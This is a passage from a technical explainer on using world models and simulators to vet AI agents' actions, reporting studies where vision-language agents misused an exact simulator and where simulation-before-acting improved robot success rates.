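$$Q(b)\le Q_{\text{WM}}(b)+e\le Q_{\text{WM}}(\hat a)+\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}+e\le Q(\hat a)+\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}+2e.$$

The error counts twice because the video can make the best candidate look worse by e and the chosen one look better by e.

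Zhang and colleagues divide the loss into error terms but don't prove a limit on any of them, so their formula doesn't guarantee a small loss. It also leaves out errors that build up over several decisions. They point out that a video can be accurate almost everywhere and still show one contact that wouldn't happen, which is enough to reverse a ranking. They therefore test whether the candidates rank in the same order in simulated and real rollouts, which is more informative than comparing pixels.

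Hard constraints cause a further problem because the proof assumes that an action close to the best one is nearly as good, with a loss at most proportional to the distance between them. A gripper that clears a shelf by a millimetre succeeds, but one 2 millimetres lower hits it. For the assumption to hold there, the constant of proportionality would have to be so large that the bound would be useless to the operator. This is another reason to test the check near its limits.

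An operator can estimate some of the terms by replacing one component at a time with a perfect one. If the agent does much better with true outcomes than with the world model's predictions, the world model is the weak part. Chen and Chen made this substitution in their household test by giving the language models true observations. If true outcomes hardly help, the operator should look at the candidates and the judge.

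### Agents that ignore or misuse a simulator

Using a planner that searched through a language model's unchecked predictions gave worse results than using no planner, because the predictions were inaccurate. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, ruled out that cause by giving agents an exact copy of the environment. Before each real action, the agent could try an action in the copy without risk. The four tasks included crossing a frozen lake with holes and pushing boxes in a puzzle where a wrong push can make the goal unreachable.

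Six of the nine vision-language models did worse on average when they had the simulator, one did equally well and two improved slightly. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every episode, and its success rate fell from 35 to 27 percent. GPT-5 used it in 21 percent of episodes, and its success rate rose only from 47 to 48 percent overall, but from 77 to 89 percent on the frozen lake. When the instructions required the models to simulate before acting, average performance fell further on every task.

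In the failed runs, agents often repeated the same actions or kept replanning without making progress. They also misread simulated results, or used the simulator to confirm a guess instead of comparing alternatives. GPT-4o helped assign these causes, so the categories are rough. Success was lower in runs with more simulator calls, but this may be because hard cases prompted more calls. The study tested nine models, all well behind current models, and included none from the Claude or Gemini families.

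Qian and colleagues suggest separate components to decide when to simulate, interpret the result and remember the goal, but they didn't test this design. They did train one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 531 examples of correct simulator use. Its success rate on the frozen lake rose from 45 to 48 percent, and its accuracy on a test of spatial questions that weren't used in training fell from 54 to 53 percent.

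For a safety check, the simpler remedy is to take the decision away from the language model, as the veto procedure described earlier does. Zhang and colleagues also use a fixed sequence in which the program always simulates, though a vision-language model still reads the results. They compared their planner with a version that used the same vision-language model and robot controls but did not simulate before acting.

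| Setting | Without simulation | With simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks combined from familiar parts | 42.0% | 72.0% |
| Familiar tasks with objects moved | 37.7% | 82.0% |
| New tasks | 40.0% | 78.0% |
| New tasks on a real robot | 10.0% | 65.0% |

The real-robot figures come from 40 trials of each version. For those tests, the researchers adapted the world model with ten recordings of failed attempts, and it could then predict successful placements, which those recordings did not contain. This somewhat supports training on failures, although the researchers did not compare it with training on the same number of successes.

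Differences this large are easy to detect, but a check that prevents rare losses needs a much longer comparison. If one errand in 200 would lose a drone, there is a 61 percent chance that 100 errands without the check would all finish without a loss. The check would then seem to have only blocked good errands. The operator should run much of the comparison in a simulator built independently of the checker's world model, and start many of the runs with low charge, heavy loads and strong wind.
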